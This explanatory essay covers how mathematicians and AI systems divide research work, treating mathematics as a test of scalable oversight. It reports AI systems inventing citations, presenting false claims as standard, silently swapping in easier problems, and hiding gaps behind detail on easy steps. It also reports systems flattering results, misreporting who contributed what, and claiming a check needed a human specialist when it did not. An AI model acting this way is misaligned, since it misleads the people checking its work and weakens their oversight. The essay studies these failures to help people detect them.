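# Division of labour between mathematicians and AI systems, and its lessons for oversight

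## Proofs, proof assistants and the tasks that can be divided

Mathematicians and AI systems can divide the work of research in several ways. An AI system may write a proof that a mathematician then reads line by line, or a mathematician may sketch an argument and leave the details to the AI system. Software may also check a proof that no person has read. In each case, someone has to decide how far to trust what the AI system produced. AI safety researchers call this oversight, and it gets harder when the overseer could not have done the work alone.

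### Informal and formal proofs

A proof starts from definitions and accepted statements and reaches its conclusion through steps that each follow from what came before. If every step follows, the conclusion holds without exception. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. Checking a million pairs of even numbers would give good evidence for the claim but would not prove it.

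The argument just given is an informal proof, meaning one written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. Informal proofs can be rigorous, but they leave out whatever a trained reader can supply, such as the rule that lets the 2 move outside the bracket. In a research paper the omissions are much larger. "A standard argument shows" may stand for several pages, and a citation for a whole book. The proof is then correct only if somebody could fill in the missing parts.

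A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader. Its author writes both the statement and the argument in an artificial language with fixed rules, so that a program can check every step mechanically. The software for writing and checking such proofs is a proof assistant. Several exist, among them Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, an account by a researcher who has put several papers into it. An introductory tutorial, *Proving Trivial Theorems in Lean*, proves in three lines that if two propositions are both true, then the first is true. The matching theorem for the second proposition is just as short:

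```
theorem second_of_two (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q := by
  intro h
  exact h.right
```

The theorem is that if p and q are both true, then q is true. The first line contains this statement, and *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) explains the parts of a similar line. The word `theorem` declares a theorem, and `second_of_two` is its name, which later proofs can cite. The bracket `(p q : Prop)` introduces p and q as arbitrary propositions. The claim is between the next colon and `:=`, where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". The word `by` opens the proof. On the second line, `intro h` assumes that "p and q" is true and names that assumption h, which leaves only q to prove. On the third, `exact h.right` completes the proof by supplying the right half of h, which is q.

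Commands such as `intro` and `exact` are called tactics. Lean's tutorial describes them as instructions for constructing a proof term, a complete proof in Lean's basic logical language. Here the term is in effect a function that turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of q. The kernel is a small program that only checks the finished term and accepts or rejects it. Lean's reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel still checks whatever term the tactic built. Users therefore mainly have to trust the kernel, and its underlying theory is simple enough for other people to write independent versions. Users can also export proof terms and verify them separately, which the guide *What is the kernel?* gives as one purpose of the design.

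A Lean file can compile even if some of its theorems have not been proved. An author can write `sorry` to close any goal without proving it, which is useful as a placeholder in unfinished work. Lean prints a warning when this happens, but the file still compiles.

The kernel checks a proof of the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), acceptance establishes that the formal statement follows, given the declared logic, axioms and libraries. It does not establish that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new.

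Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) has an example of misformalisation, a mismatch between a formal statement and what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c range over the natural numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the false statement as well-formed. This error does little harm, since nobody can prove the result. An error that makes a statement easier to prove than the author meant is more dangerous, because Lean's kernel will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

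Most authors take their definitions from Mathlib, the community library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Taylor puts it at over two million lines, which cover most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial portion of graduate school and selected research topics. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, so a mathematician who knows Lean can usually quickly read a statement that uses only its definitions. If Mathlib lacks a concept, somebody has to define it, and readers have to check that definition as well.

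### Language models and harnesses

The AI systems are built around language models, which are programs that continue text. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, adds one of them to the sequence and repeats the process. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over possible next tokens. Training fixes the function's parameters, and after that its output depends on the input text.

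The harness is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a workflow. For example, when the model outputs a request to search the literature, the harness runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The harness can also store notes between sessions, divide a job among several copies of the model and control which material each copy receives. People call the model and harness together an agent.

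Harnesses can matter a great deal. Liu describes an attempt to find an algebraic proof of a known criterion in geometry. Three mathematicians tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro through its web interface and got no solution, even after many rounds of guidance. Pharos, a harness that Liu helped to build, ran GPT-6 Astra as a coordinator with seven workers and found a proof in just under twenty hours, with no human intervention. The comparison is not clean, because Pharos used much more computation than the chat sessions. Still, it shows why a claim that a model could not prove something is incomplete without a description of the setup it ran in.

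By late 2026 AI systems had progressed from contest problems to major open questions in mathematics. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats this as the tipping point. By February 2026 models were solving over half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported an agent that settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. The same month an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about unit distances in the plane, a result that many mathematicians consider worthy of a top journal. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Liu counts 372 families of results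 in them, from about 4,000 attempted problems, or roughly one for every eleven problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* calls the most prominent open question in mathematics.

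### The tasks in a piece of research

Proving things is only part of research, which Liu describes as a loop of six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. A slightly different list is more useful for asking who does what.

1. Choosing the problem. Ernest Ryu, an optimisation theorist, picked a question from 1983 that he had already attempted a few times, and knew ten people who would appreciate an answer. OpenAI pointed a model at thousands of problems.
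2. Stating it. The question has to be exact enough to have an answer. Liu advises people who give problems to an agent to write "prove or disprove" if the statement might be false. Where a proof assistant is involved, this task includes the formal statement.
3. Finding ideas. Somebody needs a construction, an analogy or a lemma that makes the rest possible. The unit-distance disproof brought algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane.
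4. Writing the proof. The idea has to become a complete argument, in prose or in code.
5. Checking it.
6. Explaining it. Readers want to know why the proof works and what else the method can do. For the unit-distance result, nine mathematicians wrote a paper that verified and explained the model's argument.
7. Judging its worth. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude, and others verified it within a day. The conjecture is famous, but experts care mostly about its two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open.

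These tasks can be divided because each one produces something definite to hand over, such as a statement, a draft or a verdict. Ryu's work shows the division between writing and checking. ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs that contained correct and useful steps. He checked each attempt, kept the sound parts and fed them back with a new prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. About twelve hours of this, over three days, produced a proof of a simplified version, and the full result followed a few days later.

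Taylor divides the work differently. In what Taylor calls semi-autoformalisation, a person guides the definitions and statements while the language model writes the Lean code. In February 2026 this was hard and the code was poor. Within a month Taylor and a collaborator had formalised two of their joint papers in Lean, and by November more than a dozen people in their field had followed their example. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor could check that the formal versions were right. That is little work compared with writing the code, but Taylor already knew the papers, and someone new to the mathematics would start with much less knowledge.

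Dividing the work also has a disadvantage, because a system that receives one question and returns one answer has fewer chances to notice related results than a person who carries a problem through all seven tasks. Liu and a co-author asked an agent called Rethlas whether a certain family of polynomials always has only real roots. It found a counterexample in about five hours and stopped there. The two authors then turned the construction into a general method and used it to refute a second published conjecture about the same polynomials, one that nobody had asked the agent about.

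### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker, whether a person or a program, can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance passes an invalid proof. A false rejection turns down a valid one. Suppose a checker reads 200 proofs, half of them invalid, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Valid proofs | 95 | 5 | 100 |

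The checker accepts 15 of 100 invalid proofs, a false acceptance rate of 15%, and rejects 5 of 100 valid proofs, a false rejection rate of 5%. Liu treats valid proofs as the "positive" class and so uses different labels. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejects, here 85%, so the false acceptance rate is one minus TNR. The false negative rate (FNR) is the false rejection rate.

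Neither rate alone is enough to judge a checker, since one that accepts everything has an FNR of zero and one that rejects everything has a perfect TNR. Liu's criterion for a good checker is therefore that TNR should be as high as possible while FNR stays at or below a small tolerance.

Even the two rates together do not settle how far to trust an accepted proof, because that also depends on what the checker receives. In the table, 15 of the 110 accepted proofs are invalid, about 14%. Now give the same checker 200 proofs of which 180 are invalid. At the same rates it accepts 27 invalid proofs and 19 valid ones, so about 59% of what it accepts is wrong. In general, if a share π of the incoming proofs is invalid, the share of accepted proofs that are invalid is

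π(1 − TNR) / [π(1 − TNR) + (1 − π)(1 − FNR)].

An AI system that makes many attempts at hard problems can easily produce a mix like the second one. A checker who did well on papers from careful colleagues may do badly on this mix, even when checking just as carefully.

Calling a proof "invalid" also requires deciding which errors count. Sometimes the conclusion depends on the flawed step, while other errors are slips that an author could fix in a line. Rethlas accepts a proof only if its verifier finds no critical errors and no gaps. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu also worked on, classifies each suspected error as not real, minor or substantial. Two studies that use different thresholds for invalidity can report different error rates for the same checker on the same proofs.

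### Mathematics as a test of oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer, such as a person, a team or a less capable AI system, reliably judge the work of a stronger system. Ideally, these methods keep working as the gap in ability widens.

To find out whether such a method works, an experimenter has to know which of the overseer's verdicts were right. That is hard in most fields. People may argue for decades over whether a policy recommendation was sound. Mathematics defines correctness sharply, and experts can often settle a case afterwards by pointing to the step that fails or by getting a kernel to accept the proof. Liu similarly recommends research mathematics as a testbed for AI agents because correctness is objective in principle and the physical world adds no noise. But Liu also notes that long proofs are hard to confirm in full and that published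 papers contain errors, so an experimenter's answer key can be wrong too. The firmest evidence about a checker comes from proofs where somebody has pointed out a specific error, or where a kernel has accepted the proof and experts have read the formal statement.

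## Who does what in documented collaborations

Five research projects between September 2024 and September 2026 left accounts detailed enough to show who did which task. Three differ mainly in how people decided what to believe. A large online group relied on a proof assistant, a professor checked everything himself, and an economist had to rely on other AI systems. In the other two, an AI system supplied the main idea of the proof.

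### Three ways of checking the work

The Equational Theories Project studied algebraic laws such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, where ∘ is any operation that combines two elements of a set. Some laws imply others, but the law above does not imply the associative law, because averaging two numbers obeys the first and breaks the second. For every ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, the project asked whether the first implies the second, a total of 22,028,942 questions. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report that the group had answered all of them by April 2025. The proof assistant Lean checked 597,582 answers directly, and ordinary programs derived the rest using general rules. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.

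More than fifty people contributed, and most did not know each other well enough to take each other's work on trust. For the proofs they did not have to, because Lean checked them. Organisers posted tasks, a contributor claimed one and submitted code, and scripts compiled the code and ran further checks. Maintainers reviewed the definitions and theorem statements by hand, because Lean cannot check whether these express the intended mathematics.

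Conventional software answered most of the easy questions. A search through every operation on sets of two to four elements produced 524 examples that refuted about 13.6 million implications. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical rules, found many of the true ones. People worked on what was left, including about two dozen false implications that each needed a delicate construction. The hardest took several months. Some participants had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but the older provers were much better at it. The project used language models mainly to write code for its visualisation tools.

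By late 2025 language models could do more of the mathematics, though only under close supervision. *The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes work on Hermite quadrature, which estimates an integral from the values of a function and its first n − 1 derivatives at the two endpoints. The classical formula for the error requires the function to have 2n derivatives. Bui-Thanh, an engineering professor, thought that running repeated integration by parts in reverse would give a formula that needs only n. Two students worked this out by hand for n = 2 and n = 3 over about ten weeks, but found the general case too messy.

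In December 2025 he took their draft to ChatGPT and Claude and checked every result himself. One system found a mistake in the students' general formula by trying n = 3, but its own correction left out some factorials. The other system got the formula right. Later he asked for a proof that certain coefficients are symmetric, and the AI system assumed the symmetry in its argument. In its second attempt, it assumed the symmetry of a related polynomial instead. He then told it which two formulas to combine, and it produced the clean proof he published.

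Diana Weinhold, an applied economist, could not have caught errors like these. She says in *How a Non-Theorist and Two AIs Proved a Theorem* (2026) that she could not check any step of her own proofs. Her problem concerns a conservation buyer with a fixed budget who competes with a farmer for plots of land. The textbook advice is to rank plots by ecological value per dollar. In her simulations, a buyer who ignored price and bought the most ecologically valuable plots did better, because the farmer's demand sets the price, so the cheap plots are mostly not under threat. She wanted a proof that this result holds as the number of plots grows.

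ChatGPT wrote most of the proof, and Claude checked it and translated it into economic language. Weinhold carried messages between the two forty to fifty times over two weeks and added her own comments. One of these, that the two buying rules "shop in different aisles", became a lemma that the plots bought first under the value-per-dollar rule almost certainly lie in a region the farmer never touches. Later, she told a fresh ChatGPT session to look for fatal flaws, and it found a step that fails if the farmer removes a cheap plot. "The Farmer would never do that," she replied, since the farmer in the model always takes the most expensive plot first. Her reply became a five-line lemma that repaired the step.

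Her evidence that the theorems are true is weaker than in the other cases. AI systems did almost all of the checking, and the one human review she reports is a mathematician's comment: "My general feeling is that it is correct."

### Two proofs built on an AI system's idea

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a harness in which coordinator agents delegate work to other agents, and reviewer agents must approve a report before it counts as finished. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, gave it an open question from the Kourovka Notebook, a published collection of problems in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by its generators and relations, which are equations that the generators satisfy. The question is whether every finite group has a finite description in which deleting any one relation makes the group infinite.

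The system set out to prove the statement and to disprove it at the same time. According to Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, one agent had been collecting descriptions that lack the property, and a reviewer agent that was reading its report noticed a way to prove that a good description always exists. The method takes each relation r = 1 and replaces it with two relations that involve a new generator b:

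r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r².

Together these relations imply that r = 1 and b = 1, so the group does not change. The second relation gives r⁻¹b⁻¹rb = r⁻¹r² = r, and the first gives r⁻¹b⁻¹rb = b⁻²b = b⁻¹. So r = b⁻¹, which means r and b commute. The first relation then becomes b = b², so b = 1 and r = 1.

It remains to show that deleting either relation makes the group infinite. If we delete the first, b can generate an infinite group of its own. Deleting the second is harder, and the system got stuck on one case after a reviewer agent, possibly the same one as before, raised an objection. Lackenby (2026) explains in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* that the argument fails if r alone generates the group that remains when the original relation r = 1 is dropped. His published proof handles this case in a few lines. A group with a single generator is cyclic, and it stays cyclic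 when the relation is restored, so this case can only arise for cyclic groups. For those he gives a separate description with two relations.

The system confirmed the repair and wrote up the proof. Lackenby then extended the theorem to a wider class of groups and asked for a final review, which found two minor problems. The paper's referee noticed that the argument covers another class, and Lackenby added a theorem for it.

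The fifth project is the Pharos run from the previous section, in which the AI system's work needed no repair from people. The problem concerned the Miyaoka–Mori criterion, a 1986 theorem about smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations. If a curve on such a shape meets a certain positivity condition, every point of the curve lies on a rational curve, which is a curve traced out by ratios of polynomials in a single variable. The classical proof uses number systems in which some prime number equals zero. *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (Guo and Xie, 2026) presents the proof Pharos found, which does not use those number systems.

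The proof uses jets, which are power series cut off after k terms. The positivity condition yields jets whose higher coefficients are all zero. These jets are polynomials of such low degree that if they satisfy the shape's equations up to order k, they satisfy them exactly. They therefore stay on the shape and give the rational curves.

Guo and Xie posed the problem, and afterwards they checked, rewrote and expanded the argument. They had prepared notes on failed approaches for Pharos to read at the start, but someone accidentally left the notes out. About nineteen hours into the run, Guo and Xie received a progress report full of those same approaches and suggested stopping. The Pharos team continued because its rule was to keep going while Pharos still saw a promising direction, and Pharos produced the proof an hour later. Guo and Xie learned of the omission only then.

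The team ran Pharos again with the notes included. Pharos reached essentially the same proof in 11 hours 38 minutes, against 19 hours 57 minutes without them. None of the directions suggested in the notes became part of the proof. Pharos tried them first, found counterexamples within an hour that showed where each was blocked, and used these failures to work out what was still missing. The second run took longer to write its manuscript, which brought the totals to about 16 hours with the notes and 22 hours without them. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference may be chance.

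### The division task by task

The table uses the seven tasks from the previous section and adds coordination, meaning the work of deciding who does what next.

| Task | Equational Theories (2024–25) | Hermite quadrature (late 2025) | Weinhold's theorems (April 2026) | Lackenby's theorem (2026) | Miyaoka–Mori (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | Person | Person | Person, from a published list | People |
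| Stating it | People | Person | AI, from her simulation results | Published list | People |
| Finding ideas | People, with software searches | Both | Both | AI for the construction, people for the repair and extensions | AI |
| Writing the proof | People and automated provers | Mostly AI, step by step under direction | AI | AI, then edits by the person | AI, then a rewrite by people |
| Checking it | Lean for proofs, people for statements | Person, with some AI help | AI, plus one mathematician's opinion | AI, person and referee | AI, then people and Lean |
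| Explaining it | People | Person, with AI help on the text | Person and AI | Person, from an AI draft | People |
| Judging its worth | People | Person | Person | Person and referee | People |
| Coordination | People, with scripts | Person | Person, on a plan by AI | AI, with steering by the person | AI |

Proof writing shifted from people to AI more than any other task. In 2024 people wrote the difficult arguments in the Equational Theories Project and formalised many of them in Lean by hand. In September 2026 Pharos wrote a complete research proof, and a separate system of AI agents formalised the main argument within a week, for almost $50,000. Coordination also shifted towards AI. Weinhold decided herself which output to send to which system, while the main agent in Pharos started thirty approaches and moved its workers between them.

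People chose the problem and judged the result in all five cases. The AI systems gave Bui-Thanh little help with judging, since they flattered his results and sometimes called them publishable. The choice of problem matters less, however, when a company can give a model thousands of problems at once, as OpenAI did.

Who checked the work depended on what the people could follow and on whether formalisation was practical, and checking did not shift steadily towards either people or AI. Weinhold relied on AI checkers in April 2026 because she had no alternative. Five months later, Guo and Xie could read the proof themselves and also had a Lean version. Because the five projects differ in subject and difficulty, the table shows what was possible at each date but not how fast the division of labour changed.

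AI systems may be starting to help explain proofs. *On Fujita's Advanced Generalized Mukai Conjecture* (2026) grew out of a geometry proof that one AI system wrote and OpenAI posted that September. The mathematicians read the proof by putting many questions to another system, ChatGPT, but they themselves realised that the proof's techniques would also settle a further conjecture.

### Do people supply the ideas and machines the labour?

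People often describe these collaborations as human ideas plus machine labour. The Equational Theories Project comes closest to this description, since people invented the difficult constructions and software went through millions of cases. Bui-Thanh similarly assigns intuition, strategy and verification to the human, and algebra, literature searches, formatting and the exploration of possible proofs to the AI.

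But Bui-Thanh's own account includes exceptions. He had to show that two lists of coefficients agree, and he needed test functions that would isolate one coefficient at a time. He spent a good amount of time looking for them and failed. An AI system found them by multiplying (x − a)ʲ/j! by a smooth function that equals 1 near the endpoint a and 0 near the endpoint b. At a, the jth derivative of the product is 1 and the others are 0, and at b they all vanish, so only one coefficient remains. Another time, an AI system pointed out, unprompted, that a certain function in the error formula integrates to zero. Bui-Thanh saw that he could therefore subtract a constant from the second derivative before bounding it. This made the error bound 2 times tighter for x³ and 3.2 times tighter for eˣ on the interval from 0 to 1.

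For Lackenby's theorem and the Miyaoka–Mori proof, the AI systems supplied the central constructions and people did the repairing, rewriting and checking, which is the reverse of the usual description. Weinhold contributed ideas but also did the clerical work of passing messages between AI systems. The final proof in her case depends on a fluid limit, which replaces the random course of the game with a deterministic equation. Claude had suggested using a fluid limit on the first day, but ChatGPT had rejected it as too ambitious. A later ChatGPT session found a simpler version that worked.

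Sometimes a single idea has two sources. Liu describes how the mathematician Henry Bosch suggested that two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about billiards, might fit a common framework. Pharos then found the definition that made the framework work.

Mathematicians usually count it as an idea when a person applies a known tool somewhere new, so the AI systems' contributions can count as ideas even if they reused known tools. Lackenby called the AI system's strategy "really, really clever", though the pair of relations in his theorem comes from a 1954 paper by B. H. Neumann. Geometers already used jets for a different purpose, and Bui-Thanh wondered whether his test functions were in the training data.

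A bigger difficulty is that ideas and labour are hard to separate. Pharos proved 273 intermediate results, but only four are in the final proof. Its developers think the new idea came from what the main agent learned on the routes that failed, which would mean the labour produced the idea.

Who came up with the idea also affects the work of checking the proof. Bui-Thanh had planned the argument, so he knew roughly what each formula should look like. Guo and Xie had to understand an approach that neither had thought of. Lackenby could fill the gap because he knew the field, and he told Google that the system works best for users familiar with the area.

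### How far to trust these accounts

All five accounts come from people who took part or who built the tools, and all describe successes. Bui-Thanh lists selection bias among the limitations of his study. Zheng and colleagues, who built the AI co-mathematician, present three users with good results and mention that others found it less effective. Four Pharos developers wrote the detailed report on its run. Failed collaborations rarely produce a paper, so these cases show that collaborations can succeed but not how often they do.

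Even honest participants see different parts of the same events. Lackenby writes that the system proposed a solution and then found a flaw in it. Only Google's account adds that the method came from a reviewer agent that was supposed to be criticising something else. Guo and Xie recall that the second Pharos run took about ten hours, while the developers' report in the same paper gives 11 hours 38 minutes. Guo and Xie also describe their notes as a map of roads not to take, but the developers say the notes included directions that looked promising, which would explain why Pharos began with those directions.

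Summaries can also differ from what happened. In his summary, Bui-Thanh credits AI with comprehensive literature coverage and identifying the research gap. Elsewhere he writes that he did not use AI for the literature search in this project, and that no AI system formulated the research direction. He may have had other projects in mind, but a reader who saw only the summary would get the division of labour wrong.

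AI systems' accounts of who did what are also unreliable. The systems that worked with Weinhold later credited one of her messages with inspiring the fluid-limit approach, but she reports that the message contained only a complaint that the proof was assuming the worst at every step. Claude, one of the participants, also helped draft her paper and so helped describe its own role. Separately, four AI systems told her that a numerical check required a human specialist. She advertised for one and got no replies for several days, and then two new AI sessions did the check.

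Records made at the time are better evidence. The Equational Theories Project kept its discussions and code in public, and its main organiser wrote a daily log during the busiest period. Bolan and colleagues warn that reconstructing such impressions from the archives afterwards would be extremely tedious. The Pharos logs record when each of the four essential results appeared. Full transcripts are rare, though, and many readers get much less. The disclosure in *On Fujita's Advanced Generalized Mukai Conjecture* is two sentences long, and in an entry on the Riemann hypothesis, Liu says only that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. Bui-Thanh calls both of his systems "AI platforms" throughout, so readers cannot tell which one made which mistake.

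Claims about what happened in a collaboration are much easier to support than claims about what would have happened without AI. Weinhold had no reason to invent a story that gives her less credit, and neither did Guo and Xie when they admitted that they had wanted to stop the run. Readers can also find Lackenby's repair in the published proof. Bui-Thanh, by contrast, estimates that he finished in weeks what might have taken months, but nobody did the same work without AI for comparison.

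## The errors AI systems make in proofs

First Proof provides better evidence of how AI-written proofs fail than the five collaborations in the previous section, which all succeeded. In this project, research mathematicians give AI systems questions whose answers they have found themselves but not yet published. The first batch of ten questions appeared in February 2026. Most were lemmas from work in progress, and each had a proof of about five pages or less.

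In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried the questions on two public models, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and got correct answers to only two of them. Outside teams with stronger systems did better. Liu credits an internal OpenAI model with about five correct answers and Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, with six. The mathematician who set each question explained what had gone wrong in the public models' best attempts at it.

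*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) identified four types of error: invented citations, unproved claims presented as standard, easier problems silently substituted for the original, and local steps that the proof never shows fit together.

### Invented citations and unproved claims

An invented citation supports a step with a source that does not exist or does not contain the cited result. Some attempts at Andrew Blumberg's question in algebraic topology cited lemmas that are not in the well-known work they named, and one cited an invented paper as the source of the result.

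ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a more blatant error in June, in First Proof's second batch, when it had to prove a geometry theorem set by Larry Guth. The model stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was practically equivalent to the problem, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and easily deduced the answer from it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper contains no such statement. A reader can catch this kind of error by opening the cited paper.

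If a model presents an unproved claim as standard, there is no citation to check. A question from Martin Hairer shows how much damage one such claim can do. It concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure μ, a probability distribution from quantum field theory over fields in three dimensions. Adding a fixed smooth function (not identically zero) to every field gives a shifted distribution μ′. Hairer asked whether μ and μ′ are equivalent, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both. They are not, because some event has probability one under μ and zero under μ′.

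Banerjee and Bhattacharjee put this question to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one proof the model started from the claim that μ is equivalent to the Gaussian free field measure μ₀, a simpler distribution for fields without interactions. It called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and gave no source. If ~ means "is equivalent to" and μ₀′ is the shifted version of μ₀, the wrong answer follows at once:

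μ′ ~ μ₀′ ~ μ₀ ~ μ.

The first link holds because two equivalent distributions stay equivalent when we shift both by the same function. The second is a true theorem about Gaussian distributions, and the third is the model's premise. Every deduction is valid, but the premise is false in three dimensions. It is true in two, so it may sound right to a reader who half-remembers the subject. Hairer saw the same false premise in attempts by the stronger models.

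Mathematicians also call steps standard, often with good reason, so this type of error has no sharp boundary. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes five mathematicians who graded an AI proof that relied on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four accepted the step and the fifth marked the proof incorrect, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

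### Substituted problems and steps that do not fit together

Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, whose long-run distribution is given by certain polynomials. She ruled out chains whose transition probabilities are themselves described with those polynomials. The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which breaks this rule. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes moves between states x and y equally often in both directions and accepts a move from x to y with probability min(1, P(y)/P(x)), where P is the target distribution. Since

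P(x) · min(1, P(y)/P(x)) = min(P(x), P(y)) = P(y) · min(1, P(x)/P(y)),

moves from x to y balance moves from y to x, and the distribution P does not change. This is correct for any P at all, so it reveals nothing about the one Williams asked about. In other attempts the models replaced her polynomials with related ones, for which she and two co-authors had already published an answer.

Paul Nelson asked whether a single function works for every member of a certain family. Some of the model's attempts chose a different function for each member, which is much easier and already known. Some of these attempts included a note that the problem solved was weaker, but others did not.

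The last type of error occurred in attempts to answer Mohammed Abouzaid's question of whether a surface made of flat faces can be smoothed while keeping a certain geometric property. The two best attempts correctly smoothed the surface near each corner but failed to combine this with a smoothing along the edges. One relied on regions around the edges that do not overlap the regions around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. In the other, smoothing the corners changed the surface's shape near the edges, so the method for the edges no longer applied.

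In his published comment, Abouzaid said he knew the proof had to have a gap, because the model never discussed whether its separate choices were compatible, though he had to read carefully to find it. He thought the gap could be filled with a lot of extra computation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee credit him with the remark that such a proof looks complete, but his comment is closer to the opposite.

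Some errors do not fit these four types. In answering Shmuel Weinberger's question, the models stated a false lemma about the Lefschetz number, an integer that mathematicians use to detect the fixed points of a map. His counterexample, a translation of the real line such as x → x + 1, has no fixed points, but its Lefschetz number, as the models defined it, is −1, not 0. Weinberger also knew of examples that have every property the proofs used but for which the conclusion is false, so no proof along those lines could work.

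### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee measured the first two types in a small sample. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the questions from Hairer, Nelson and Blumberg and obtained eight proofs, all of them wrong. A program extracted 22 citations and searched for them on a preprint server. It found matches for 16 but could not determine whether the other six were real, so the audit did not confirm that any citation was invented. One author also read the proofs and found that all eight contained an unsupported claim on which the conclusion depended.

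They also built a detector for these claims. It searches for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument", and a second language model then checks whether each flagged sentence makes a non-trivial claim that the proof needs but does not support. The second model confirmed five flags, and all five were correct according to the manual reading, so the detector's precision (the share of confirmed flags that were correct) was 100%. The five flags came from four of the eight faulty proofs, so its recall (the share of faulty proofs it caught) was 50%.

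The four proofs the check missed did not use the phrases it looks for. In one, the model expanded powers of a shifted field with the ordinary binomial formula, although in this theory the shift introduces extra correction terms. In another, the model applied a real theorem to an integral with an additional factor that the theorem does not cover. To find such errors, a checker has to compare a theorem's conditions with the case at hand.

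Eight proofs are far too few to estimate how common each type of error is, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker than the models First Proof tested. The authors chose the three questions because the mathematicians' comments already pointed to these two types, and a single reader decided which claims were unsupported. Every proof in the sample was faulty, so the detector's perfect precision does not show how often it would flag a sound one. The citation result is also weaker than it looks, because the program accepted a matching surname as enough and matched one reference to a paper on gravitational waves.

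The audit does support the narrower point that a model can assert something false without citing anything. Many people propose to reduce errors by letting models retrieve real papers, but that may prevent only invented citations.

### Detail in the easy parts

First Proof's second batch is a larger sample from stronger systems. Expert referees read 39 solutions from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to explain routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another covered easy material at length but gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant books and papers.

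A step missing from an AI system's proof can be as hard as the problem itself. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reduced a question in probability to two lemmas and cited sources for them that contain neither. A slightly weaker version of one lemma is a form of an open conjecture. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports a similar error in a paper that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote with an AI system in eight prompts. The system proved the main result but assumed an open problem in a corollary. It corrected the proof after a hint.

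A wrong citation can also hide the hard step. One problem was to show that a random process has only one equilibrium distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof needed a property to hold everywhere, which the model itself had called the key point. It then cited a result that gives the property only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions is the hard part of the problem. The editors noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

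The errors cluster in the hardest steps, so detail is a poor sign that a proof is correct. A reader who checks a few passages at random will mostly find routine steps that are right.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, offer two possible reasons why models overlook flaws in their own proofs. Training may reward guessing and bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. They do not decide between the two, but they found that a model notices more flaws if it checks the finished proof separately from the reasoning that produced it.

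### Correct answers to misread questions

Aletheia works in this way. It writes a proof in ordinary prose, checks it and revises it until its checker approves or it runs out of attempts. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran it on the 700 problems then marked open in an online database of questions posed by Erdős. The checker let through 212 answers, and Feng and colleagues report how mathematicians graded them:

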